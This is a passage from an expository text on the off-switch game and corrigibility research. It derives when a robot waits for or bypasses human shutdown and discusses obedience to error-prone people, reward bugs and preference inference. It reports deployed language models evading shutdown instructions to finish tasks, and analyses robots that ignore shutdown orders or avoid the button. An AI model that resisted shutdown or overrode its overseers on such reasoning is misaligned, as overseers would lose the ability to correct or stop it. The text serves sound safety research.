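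The participants answered a hypothetical question and never taught a robot. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found that when people teach a robot directly, they change their signals to make up for its mistakes. That finding gives Lazarski and Fisac some support, since their robot needs people who adapt to it. But the participants' answers suggest that a robot which expects every teacher to use the same kind of signal will misunderstand many of them. Someone who waits in the cooking task may be asking for a sandwich, as in Malik and colleagues' solution, or may just be giving the robot a chance to work it out.

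## Will a robot let itself be switched off by someone who makes mistakes?

A robot can learn what someone wants when they press its off switch, just as it can when they reach for the coffee grinder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game on this idea, in response to an old worry that a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. As their co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They asked whether that reason disappears when the robot's goal is to help a person and it isn't sure what the person wants.

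### Act, wait or shut down

The robot is considering a single action, such as brewing coffee with the last of the beans. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, in a way that gives the person no chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this. The result is worth U.
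- It can tell the person its plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- It can shut itself down, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

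A rational person lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive, because the person might prevent a loss or approve a gain. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

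The proof doesn't depend on how confident the robot is, as long as it isn't certain. If the robot knows that U = 1, waiting is worth π(1), which is less than 1 unless the person is sure to approve. If it knows that U = −1, waiting is worth −π(−1), which is less than 0 unless the person is sure to refuse. A certain robot therefore has no reason to wait for anyone who might get the decision wrong, and with a perfectly rational person it is merely indifferent. (The formula printed for this case in the off-switch paper has its two lines swapped, but the conclusion is right.)

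Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

### How many mistakes are too many?

To allow for mistakes, they replaced the rational person with a Boltzmann-rational one. With only two options, worth U and 0, the Boltzmann formula becomes

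π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/T))

where T is the temperature, so a higher T means a less reliable person.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and shutting down is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on the person:

| Person | Chance of deciding correctly | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
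| T = 0.5 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| T = 1 | 73% | 0.48 | −0.02 |

At T = 1, the robot does slightly better by ignoring the off switch. In this example, Δ is the person's chance of deciding correctly minus 0.75, the robot's chance of being right if it acts at once. So the robot waits only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. The incentive to wait disappears at T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91.

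The threshold changes as the robot learns. If other evidence makes it 95% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for someone with a T below 0.34. A person with T = 0.5 could then no longer stop the robot, even though their judgement is as good as before.

Δ also depends on the stakes. If the action is worth +2 or −2 instead, the person with T = 1 decides correctly 88% of the time, and Δ rises to 0.26. This follows from the Boltzmann assumption that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. The assumption is convenient for safety because it makes the robot more willing to wait when more is at stake, but it doesn't fit the toddler, who is unlikely to judge a serious fault in the car better than a trivial one.

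### The formula for Δ

For a general result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The derivation takes three steps:

1. For a normally distributed U and any smooth function f, integration by parts gives E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].
2. With π as the function f, the value of waiting is μE[π] + σ²E[π′].
3. The better alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Subtracting it leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]) in the first case and σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π] in the second.

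In the first case the robot's best guess is to act, and 1 − E[π] is the probability that the person switches it off. In the second its best guess is to shut down, and E[π] is the probability that the person lets it go ahead. Either way, this is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, which the paper calls a correction. So

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(correction)

The first term is the benefit of having a person whose response depends on U. The slope π′ measures how much the chance of approval rises when the action gets slightly better, and for a Boltzmann-rational person it equals π(1 − π)/T. The slope is multiplied by σ² because the person's response is worth more when the robot is less sure of U. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if corrections had nothing to do with U, as when lightning knocks it out.

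With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the two terms change as follows:

| Person | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|·Pr(correction) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| T = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| T = 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

As the person becomes noisier, corrections become more frequent and less informative. The off-switch paper leaves the boundary between waiting and not waiting as an inequality between expectations and plots it. For a Boltzmann-rational person it simplifies, and the robot has a positive incentive to wait exactly when

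σ² > 2T|μ|

To see why, take μ > 0, so that Δ = −E[U(1 − π(U))]. Multiplying the normal density by 1 − π(U) gives a function that is symmetric around zero, times exp(kU), where k = μ/σ² − 1/(2T). If k is zero, positive and negative values of U cancel out and Δ is zero. If k is positive, the positive values outweigh the negative ones and Δ is negative. The case μ < 0 is symmetric. If μ = 0, the robot always waits, however noisy the person is, because it has no preference between acting and switching off that the person's mistakes could override.

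In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot served a population of customers, each of whom gave it a noisy signal of what they wanted. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

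### What the change achieved

The first theorem guaranteed that a robot with any uncertainty at all would wait for a rational person. That safety guarantee no longer holds once the person can make mistakes. Whether the robot waits then depends on how uncertain it is relative to how often the person is wrong.

The new theorem is progress by Lakatos's standard for mathematics, because it covers the people who were counterexamples to the old one and still includes the rational person as a special case. It also has consequences the old one didn't have. For example, a robot may stop deferring to someone simply because it has learned more.

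The boundary still describes an ideal robot and a modelled person. To test it, researchers would have to estimate T from people's decisions at a real off switch, measure the robot's μ and σ², and check whether people do better with a robot that waits on one side of the boundary and acts on the other. Neither the off-switch paper nor the later papers on the game discussed below report such an experiment. They also don't test the simpler question of whether people make fewer mistakes at an off switch as the stakes rise.

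Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues on deployed large language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave a model a series of tasks and warned it that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Some models sometimes got round the shutdown instruction to finish the tasks. This supports the original worry about machines with tasks to complete. But it neither confirms nor refutes the formula for Δ, because nobody built these models to maximise a reward they were unsure about, or measured how reliable they took the person to be.

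### Other kinds of mistake

The normal distribution and the Boltzmann rule are convenient assumptions, but either could be wrong. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to allow any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. They noticed that when there are only two options, a mistake always means choosing the worse one. An unreliable person is therefore equivalent to a random mixture of two rational people, one who wants the best for the real person and one who wants the opposite.

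They conclude that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average value g of a good action, the average value −h of a bad one, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the person decides correctly in each case. The values are

acting: pg − (1 − p)h

waiting: p·r₊·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)·h

Their main theorem prints r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, as the last line of its proof does. The robot prefers waiting to acting if the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains the person blocks, that is, if (1 − p)·r₋·h > p(1 − r₊)·g. Unlike the Boltzmann model, this model can describe a nervous person. In the ±1 example, a person who stops every bad action and 30% of the good ones is right 77.5% of the time, which is just enough for the robot to wait.

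The formula is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. It is correct if the person's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or bad, but it can be wrong if the chance also depends on how good or bad the action is. Suppose U is equally likely to be 9, 1, −1 or −9, and the person always judges the large values correctly and the small ones wrongly. The person approves the actions worth 9 and −1, so waiting is worth (9 − 1)/4 = 2. The formula gives 0 from its five numbers, because the person is right half the time about both good and bad actions, and the average gain and loss are both 5. A Boltzmann-rational person also makes fewer mistakes about large values, so the formula underestimates the value of waiting in the case it was meant to generalise.

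Averaging only over the actions that the person approves fixes this. The original paper's main conclusion is that whether the robot should wait depends on its uncertainty and on how well the person's decisions track U. With the fix, that conclusion holds without the normal distribution or the Boltzmann rule.

### More rounds and questions that cost something

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed three assumptions in turn. They also let the robot choose whether to obey a shutdown command, since a capable machine might be able to refuse.

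The first change was to let the game last for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and a rational person tells it to shut down. In the original game it would comply, because it has learned that the action is bad and there is nothing else to do. In the longer game it has 99 rounds left and might learn that the second action is good, so it ignores the shutdown command, does nothing for one round, and then proposes that action, even though the person is still rational.

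Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking the robot to shut down. A rational person who thinks the other action might be useful would then say "wait". If they say "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer, so it has no reason to refuse. The problem arose because the person had only two answers, which were enough in the one-round game.

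The second change was to let the person make mistakes. In a long game the robot may ask the person to approve a whole plan, with different actions for different circumstances, and people are likely to judge long plans badly. If the robot knows that the person wrongly rejects good plans 10% of the time, it may sometimes do better by ignoring a rejection. One remedy is to have the person approve only small steps, which are easier to judge.

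That remedy causes problems when combined with the third change, which added a penalty for each question, because the number of questions now grows with the number of steps. A household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be safe but so annoying that it would be nearly useless. In the ±1 example, the robot gains 0.25 by consulting a rational person, so it will act without asking if the penalty is greater than 0.25. The robot can save the person's time by asking fewer, larger questions, but the person is then more likely to make mistakes, so no question size avoids both problems.

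The strict result fails under each of the three changes, but Freedman and Gleave argue that a weaker one holds. Their robots typically respond to a shutdown command by pausing, asking for more information or acting cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This seems sensible for everyday mistakes, though the argument rests on a few worked cases and puts no bound on the harm such a robot could do.

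In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

### A rational person who knows less than the robot

In all these versions the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the rational person and dropped this assumption. In their main example, a person asks a robot to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has some code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

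| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person has to decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, running the code has an average value of −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the person approves. The average over all four cases is then 1. The pair can do better if the robot runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the version 2.0 code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

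A robot can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. Suppose the robot has the version 1.0 code. If it waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code would work, and approves on version 2.0, where it wouldn't. The person reasons faultlessly but looks wrong to the robot every time. A robot that models people as error-prone could easily mistake missing information for irrationality.

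One of the original conclusions still holds in a more general form. If the person knows everything the robot knows, there is always a best pair of policies in which the robot waits every time, even if neither knows the full situation. Likewise, a robot that knows everything the person knows never needs to wait. If either one can tell the other everything they have seen, the one who is told can decide alone.

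Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot wait less. In a second example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the robot does best by always waiting, and the pair averages 1. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run type A code immediately and wait only with type B. The person can then infer from the wait that the code is type B, and refuses only version 1.0. This avoids the worst outcome in the table and raises the average to 4/3, but the robot now consults the person half as often.

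The question works partly as a signal here, like the pause in the cooking task. But Garber and colleagues found that better information can still make the robot wait less when the person ignores what a question implies. They also found that letting the robot send a limited message before it acts can have the same effect.

In these games, a robot that doesn't wait is by definition doing what is best for the person on average. That is reassuring only if the payoffs include everything the person cares about, and Garber and colleagues point out that they may not. Their proofs show only that cases like their examples exist, and they also ask whether such cases are common in practice.

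### Learning from stated preferences

The original game also doesn't explain where the robot's belief comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the person compares pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the answers to estimate how much the person likes each recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then replace the person's usual recipe with a new one, do nothing, or ask the person first.

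The person's mistakes also take a different form. In one version, normally distributed noise affects how good each option seems, so the person often gets close comparisons wrong. In another, the person can't tell two options apart if the difference is too small.

Both halves of the original result still hold. When the person is rational and there is no penalty for asking, the robot never does worse by asking. When the person makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to ask only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty alone isn't enough. If there is a penalty for asking, a robot that is certain about the person's preferences never asks, even when the person is rational.

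Benavoli and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom gave 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never asked the person. Three robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and which approximation they used made little difference. The authors conclude that designers shouldn't estimate preferences with a model that gives only point predictions, such as a standard neural network. The simulation shows that the theorem still applies when the robot can only approximate its calculations, but it can't show how often a robot should ask real people.

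### Mistakes that come from the question

People sometimes give inconsistent answers because they have been forced to choose. Suppose someone values a hot drink for its taste and for its effect on sleep. Coffee scores 2 for taste and 0 for sleep, while tea scores 0 for taste and 2 for sleep, so neither is better in both respects. If the person has to pick one, they may give taste slightly more weight one day and sleep slightly more the next, and so change their answer without changing their values.

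In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that under a model like this, a fully rational person looks to the robot like someone who makes random errors, and looks more random when the two values conflict. The earlier result then applies, so a robot that is certain of its estimate will avoid asking that person, even though they have made no mistakes. They argue that the standard way of collecting preferences to train language models has this fault, because people usually have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable.

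The paper's remedy is to let people say when they can't compare options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. If the person is rational, no alternative is then clearly better than asking. This is weaker than the original theorem, which made waiting for the person's decision the best choice for an uncertain robot. When options are incomparable, the robot may now have no best choice. The remedy also suggests an experiment, which the paper doesn't report. If forced choices cause much of the apparent noise, people who are allowed to answer "I can't compare these" should contradict themselves less often in the comparisons they do make.

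For shutdown, the same paper instead ranks obeying the instruction above every task, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. It assumes that the person's mistakes affect only the ranking of tasks, because an instruction to shut down is simple enough for anyone to get right. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, similarly combines five utilities in strict order, including one for deference and one for keeping the switch accessible. He proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game.

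These proposals change the game more than a new human model does. In the original game, the robot wasn't designed to value its off switch, and it waited for the person's decision only because that decision was informative. Here the designer builds in obedience from the start, so the robot would obey no matter how often the person is right, even if that person were a toddler.

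## When should a robot obey a person who gives bad orders?

A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues studied how much performance a robot loses by always obeying a person who makes mistakes. In their model, the person gives a new order at every step, so the robot can judge the latest order by the earlier ones.

### Orders as evidence

At step n the person orders an action o_n, and the robot takes an action a_n, which may differ from o_n. Each available action a has a list of features φ_n(a), such as the strength and temperature of a drink. The action's reward is the weighted sum θ·φ_n(a), and only the person knows the weights θ. Milli and colleagues mostly study a repeated game in which the robot's action at one step doesn't affect the next.

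The person is Boltzmann-rational and gives each order with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ_n(o)/T). A blindly obedient robot always does what it is told. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far, including the latest, to make an estimate θ̂_n, and takes the action with the highest θ̂_n·φ_n(a). Two quantities describe how it behaves:

obedience: O_n = P(a_n = o_n)

autonomy advantage: A_n = E[θ·φ_n(a_n) − θ·φ_n(o_n)]

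Obedience is the probability that the robot complies, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns compared with complying. (The paper writes Δ for this advantage, but Δ already stands for the incentive to wait in the off-switch game.) The extra reward is zero whenever the robot complies, so the robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### What the optimal robot does

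The optimal robot chooses the best action for the average θ in its belief. If its model is correct, it never does worse on average than a blindly obedient robot, because obeying is always one of its options.

Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is rational. If the person is rational, every θ that the robot still considers possible makes the latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. If the person makes mistakes, the robot's estimate still approaches the true θ unless its prior ruled it out, so the robot can eventually recognise a bad order and do something better.

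Suppose someone orders coffee or tea every morning, always prefers the same one, and gets a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. The robot starts with even odds. With T = 1, each order is right with probability 0.73. The optimal robot makes whichever drink the person has ordered more often, and we can assume that it obeys when there is a tie. It can't disobey before the third morning, when someone who has ordered coffee twice and now orders tea gets coffee. The autonomy advantage grows as follows:

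| Order | Person with T = 1 | Person with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 9th | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 25th | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| in the long run | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The person with T = 2 gives more bad orders, so the robot can eventually gain more by correcting those orders. But each of that person's orders is weaker evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn. In this example, the robot's advantage doesn't become larger with the less reliable person until the 23rd order. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They also proved that if the robot's estimate converges to the true θ, its advantage approaches the maximum and its obedience falls to the proportion of orders that are right.

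These results are new consequences of assuming that people make mistakes. The off-switch game had already implied that a robot may defer less as it learns. This model also specifies how far and how fast obedience should fall, depending on T. All the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulated people.

The guarantee that the robot does at least as well as an obedient one holds on average over all the preferences it considers possible. Suppose it starts 80% sure that the person prefers tea, and T = 1. One order for coffee raises the odds of coffee only from 0.25 to 0.68, so the robot makes tea whatever the first order is. It is right 80% of the time, compared with 73% if it obeyed, but everyone who wanted coffee gets tea that morning.

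The model also assumes that preferences never change. If someone orders coffee for ten mornings and then comes to prefer tea, a robot that started with even odds on coffee and tea will treat the first nine orders for tea as mistakes and keep making coffee until the tenth.

A robot may also have reason to disobey because it knows something the person doesn't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models this case and identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm but never achieves what the person wanted.

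### An estimate that favours obedience

The optimal robot can need a great deal of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied simpler estimates. The most useful was the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the θ that would make the orders so far most probable.

They prove that a robot using this estimate is at least as obedient to the first order as any other inferring robot. If θ makes some other action better than the ordered one, the person would give that order with a probability of at most one half. If another θ makes the ordered action the best, multiplying all its weights by a large number brings the probability close to 1. The estimate is therefore a θ for which the order is best, and the robot obeys. (The designer has to limit the size of θ, because otherwise a larger one would always fit slightly better.) The robot refuses only orders that aren't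 best under any θ, and no other inferring robot would follow those either.

The maximum-likelihood robot also takes the same actions if it has the wrong value of T. The probability of an order depends only on θ/T, so a robot that assumes twice the true T gets an estimate of θ twice as large, and its ranking of the actions doesn't change. This is exact only when the estimate stays below the size limit, which happens once no single θ can explain every order.

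The optimal robot's actions can change with the value of T it assumes, because T determines how heavily it weighs an order against the prior. In the example with the 80% prior for tea, a robot that assumes T = 1 makes tea after the first order for coffee, but one that assumes T = 0.5 makes coffee. The maximum-likelihood robot makes coffee in both cases. If the prior is accurate and T really is 1, it gets less reward than the optimal robot, because it is right 73% of the time instead of 80%.

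Milli and colleagues suggest that this robustness may explain why the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, which amounts to maximum likelihood with T = 1, works well in practice. This is plausible when people's errors roughly follow the Boltzmann rule, but the theorem doesn't cover other kinds of error. For example, someone who always underestimates how long coffee will keep them awake will mislead this robot whatever value of T it assumes.

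### Features the robot doesn't know about

The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and T = 2, with weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions. The simulated person is more reliable than T = 2 might suggest, because two random actions typically differ in value by about 4.5, and at that gap the person prefers the better one by about 9 to 1.

Milli and colleagues gave the maximum-likelihood robot either too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than with the right ones, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage. When features were missing, it obeyed too little, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot.

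A robot with extra features has more ways to explain an order, so it takes longer to conclude that the order was a mistake, while a robot with missing features may be unable to explain a good order. Suppose a robot can make coffee with one, two or four spoonfuls, and its only feature is the number of spoonfuls. Four is best if θ is positive and one is best if θ is negative, so no θ makes two better than both of the others. When somebody orders two, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is slightly negative, so the robot makes the weakest coffee, however often the person asks for two. Adding the square of the number of spoonfuls as a second feature would solve the problem, because a reward such as 4 × spoonfuls − spoonfuls² gives one, two and four spoonfuls values of 3, 4 and 0.

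More evidence therefore doesn't always correct the robot. Hadfield-Menell calls this persistent misalignment, because the robot keeps taking bad actions some of the time indefinitely. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he described such a robot as "confidently wrong". He argued that a robot should weigh whether to obey only if its designers have identified the relevant features well, and should otherwise defer for a long initial period. But when a robot has more features, the person has to provide more information before it becomes useful.

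### Checking for missing features

Milli and colleagues propose a test that uses an initial period of obedience. The robot follows the first B orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been the first and only one it had received. It then calculates the proportion of orders it would have obeyed:

Õ₁ = (1/B) Σ_i 1[ argmax_a θ̂₁(o_i)·φ_i(a) = o_i ]

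The bracket equals 1 if the robot would have obeyed order i and 0 if not. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always obey a first order, so a low proportion suggests that features are missing. In that case the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations with B = 10, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

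The test would catch the coffee robot with one feature, because it wouldn't have obeyed any of the orders for two spoonfuls. But the test detects missing features only if some orders can't be justified without them. If there are just two drinks to choose from, each is best under some θ, so the robot always passes. With ten randomly generated actions, each is also best under some θ if the robot knows at least nine features. A robot in the simulation that knew nine of the ten relevant features would therefore pass however long the initial period was. Missing one feature in ten may do little harm on average, but it could do a lot if the person cares most about that feature.

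The test and the maximum-likelihood estimate are mostly fixes for risks created by assuming that people make mistakes. If people were rational, a robot could just obey, without knowing T or which features matter. A wrong T or a missing feature becomes dangerous only when the robot may treat an order as a mistake. The finding about extra features also responds to this risk, but its advice to give a robot too many features when in doubt could be tested with real users.

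*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests a different check with real people. The robot estimates β = 1/T along with the person's preferences. If β is low for every set of preferences it considers, the robot concludes that its model can't explain what the person is doing.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. When they were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the robot's features, the robot inferred the right preference with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of its features, β was low throughout. But from a different starting position, some people in this second task also avoided the laptop, and the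 robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, a low β means the person is unreliable, so the robot eventually has more to gain by overruling them. Bobu and colleagues instead treat a low β as a sign that the robot may be missing something and should learn less from what the person did. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that behaviour alone sometimes can't show which interpretation is right.

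### When the mistake is in the robot's code

Carey considers a robot whose model is wrong because of a programming error in the reward function, rather than missing features. In his main example, the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where there should be a minus, but the robot's model does not include this possibility.

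| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward: 2 − 52θ | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty reward: 2 + 52θ | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action, either version | 1 | 1 |

When θ = 1, the person orders the safe action. A robot with the faulty reward believes that the risky action is better whether θ is 0 or 1. It assumes that the person chooses randomly less than 1% of the time, and it can explain the order only as one of these random choices, so it learns nothing about θ from the order. It takes the risky action, and the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. The person gains at most 2 in any other game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

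Next, Carey lets the person order a shutdown after the robot has taken the first step towards the risky outcome. The faulty robot ignores this order too. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but certain of the formula that contains the error. The theorem that the optimal robot never does worse than an obedient one doesn't apply here, because it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures.

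A better model of human error wouldn't correct the plus sign, but assuming that people sometimes make mistakes helps hide the problem. If the robot assumed a perfectly rational person, the order for the safe action would be impossible under both values of θ. The posterior from Bayes' rule would then be undefined, and a designer could at least notice that something was wrong.

Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

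This works only if the faulty robot can't avoid receiving the shutdown order, because it will if it can. The designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but a working robot would then shut down too and never do anything useful. They could instead make the reward equal to what the robot would expect to get by carrying on, which is known as utility indifference. In the simple version that Carey considers, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

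He also shows that a robot can pass the test for missing features and still be dangerous. For example, a kitchen robot might be unable to tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee and always make the ordinary kind. If the person orders decaffeinated every day, the robot records each order as "coffee" and its model appears to be perfect, but after the initial period it makes ordinary coffee every day. If a robot instead confuses shutting down with carrying on, it may never obey a shutdown order.

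Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that engineers could verify. Even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, the module should be able to override everything else, and the robot should have a small incentive to keep it and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. He thinks such a system could be described as an assistance game but doesn't give a design. His examples show that the incentives are harder to get right than the override.

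### Is this a fair criticism?

An adviser on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replied to Carey in a comment on that post. As far as the adviser knew, the developers of assistance games never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. The adviser also pointed out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

This is a fair defence of the original theorems, which state their assumptions, but a weaker one of relying on them for safety, because people most need a shutdown button when something else in the machine has gone wrong. The adviser accepts much of this, and gives the example of a robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide you have a cognitive bias against admitting what you like. Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that simply building present-day systems as solutions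 to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

Carey and Everitt (2023) later proved, in *Human Control*, that a robot in an assistance game will shut down whenever it should if four very demanding conditions hold. The robot must be able to work out the person's values exactly, know everything the person has observed, and control its own shutdown, and the person must never order an unnecessary shutdown.

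Even then, the robot might shut down at the right times while ignoring the person's instructions. Carey and Everitt argue that people are in control only if the robot would still obey them after they changed their minds. The robot that keeps making coffee through nine orders for tea fails this standard, however large its autonomy advantage was before the person's tastes changed.

Carey and Everitt suggest having the robot maximise reward under three constraints. It must shut down whenever it is told to, it must make sure the person asks for a shutdown when one is needed, and shutting it down must do no harm on average. A robot that meets all three is guaranteed not to leave the person worse off on average. But the second and third constraints depend on the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that function could just tell the robot to maximise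 it. They hope approximations will help, such as training a robot to prefer actions whose effects are small or reversible.

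## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour if the person's rationality is unknown?

Suppose someone makes coffee every morning, although there is always tea in the cupboard. They may like coffee and choose well. They may prefer tea but consistently choose the wrong drink. Or they may not care what they drink and make coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict coffee again tomorrow, so another year of watching won't help a robot decide between them. But the robot should make coffee if the first explanation is true and tea if the second is.

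The optimal and Boltzmann-rational human models build in an answer to this question by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. A designer who doesn't want to make that assumption needs to know how much behaviour can reveal about preferences without it.

### Ambiguities that more observation can fix

Some ambiguities in IRL are much older. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the subject back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an optimal way of controlling a system reveals the costs it minimises. Scale is one source of ambiguity, since doubling every reward leaves an optimal person's behaviour unchanged. Bonuses that cancel out are another. For any function Φ of the state, the reward functions

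R(s, a, s′) and R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

have the same optimal policies in every environment, as Ng and colleagues showed in 1999. It is as if the person earned a point for picking up a cup and had to give it back on putting the cup down. A robot that just wants to act well for an optimal person can ignore both ambiguities, because its best action is the same under all of these reward functions.

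Other ambiguities do matter, but the robot can reduce them by observing the person in different environments. Someone who walks to the kitchen every morning may want coffee or may just like the kitchen, and moving the coffee machine into the hall would show which. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who watches a person act optimally in suitably chosen environments can recover the reward for each state, up to scale and an added constant.

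Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is couldn't determine that person's preferences, even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and bad habits. The pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π. The human model in an assistance game is a planner in this sense, since it gives the person's behaviour for each possible θ.

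Any reward function at all is compatible with any policy. For a given R, take the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. This proof is trivial, but some compatible pairs are more troubling because they look like ordinary explanations turned upside down. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so every explanation of a person's behaviour has a mirror image that fits equally well. If a fairly rational person who likes coffee fits the evidence, so does a person who likes tea and reliably chooses what they like least.

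Three other pairs are important in the argument because they are so easy to construct. The paper calls them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| always follows π, whatever the reward | zero for everything | nothing matters to them |
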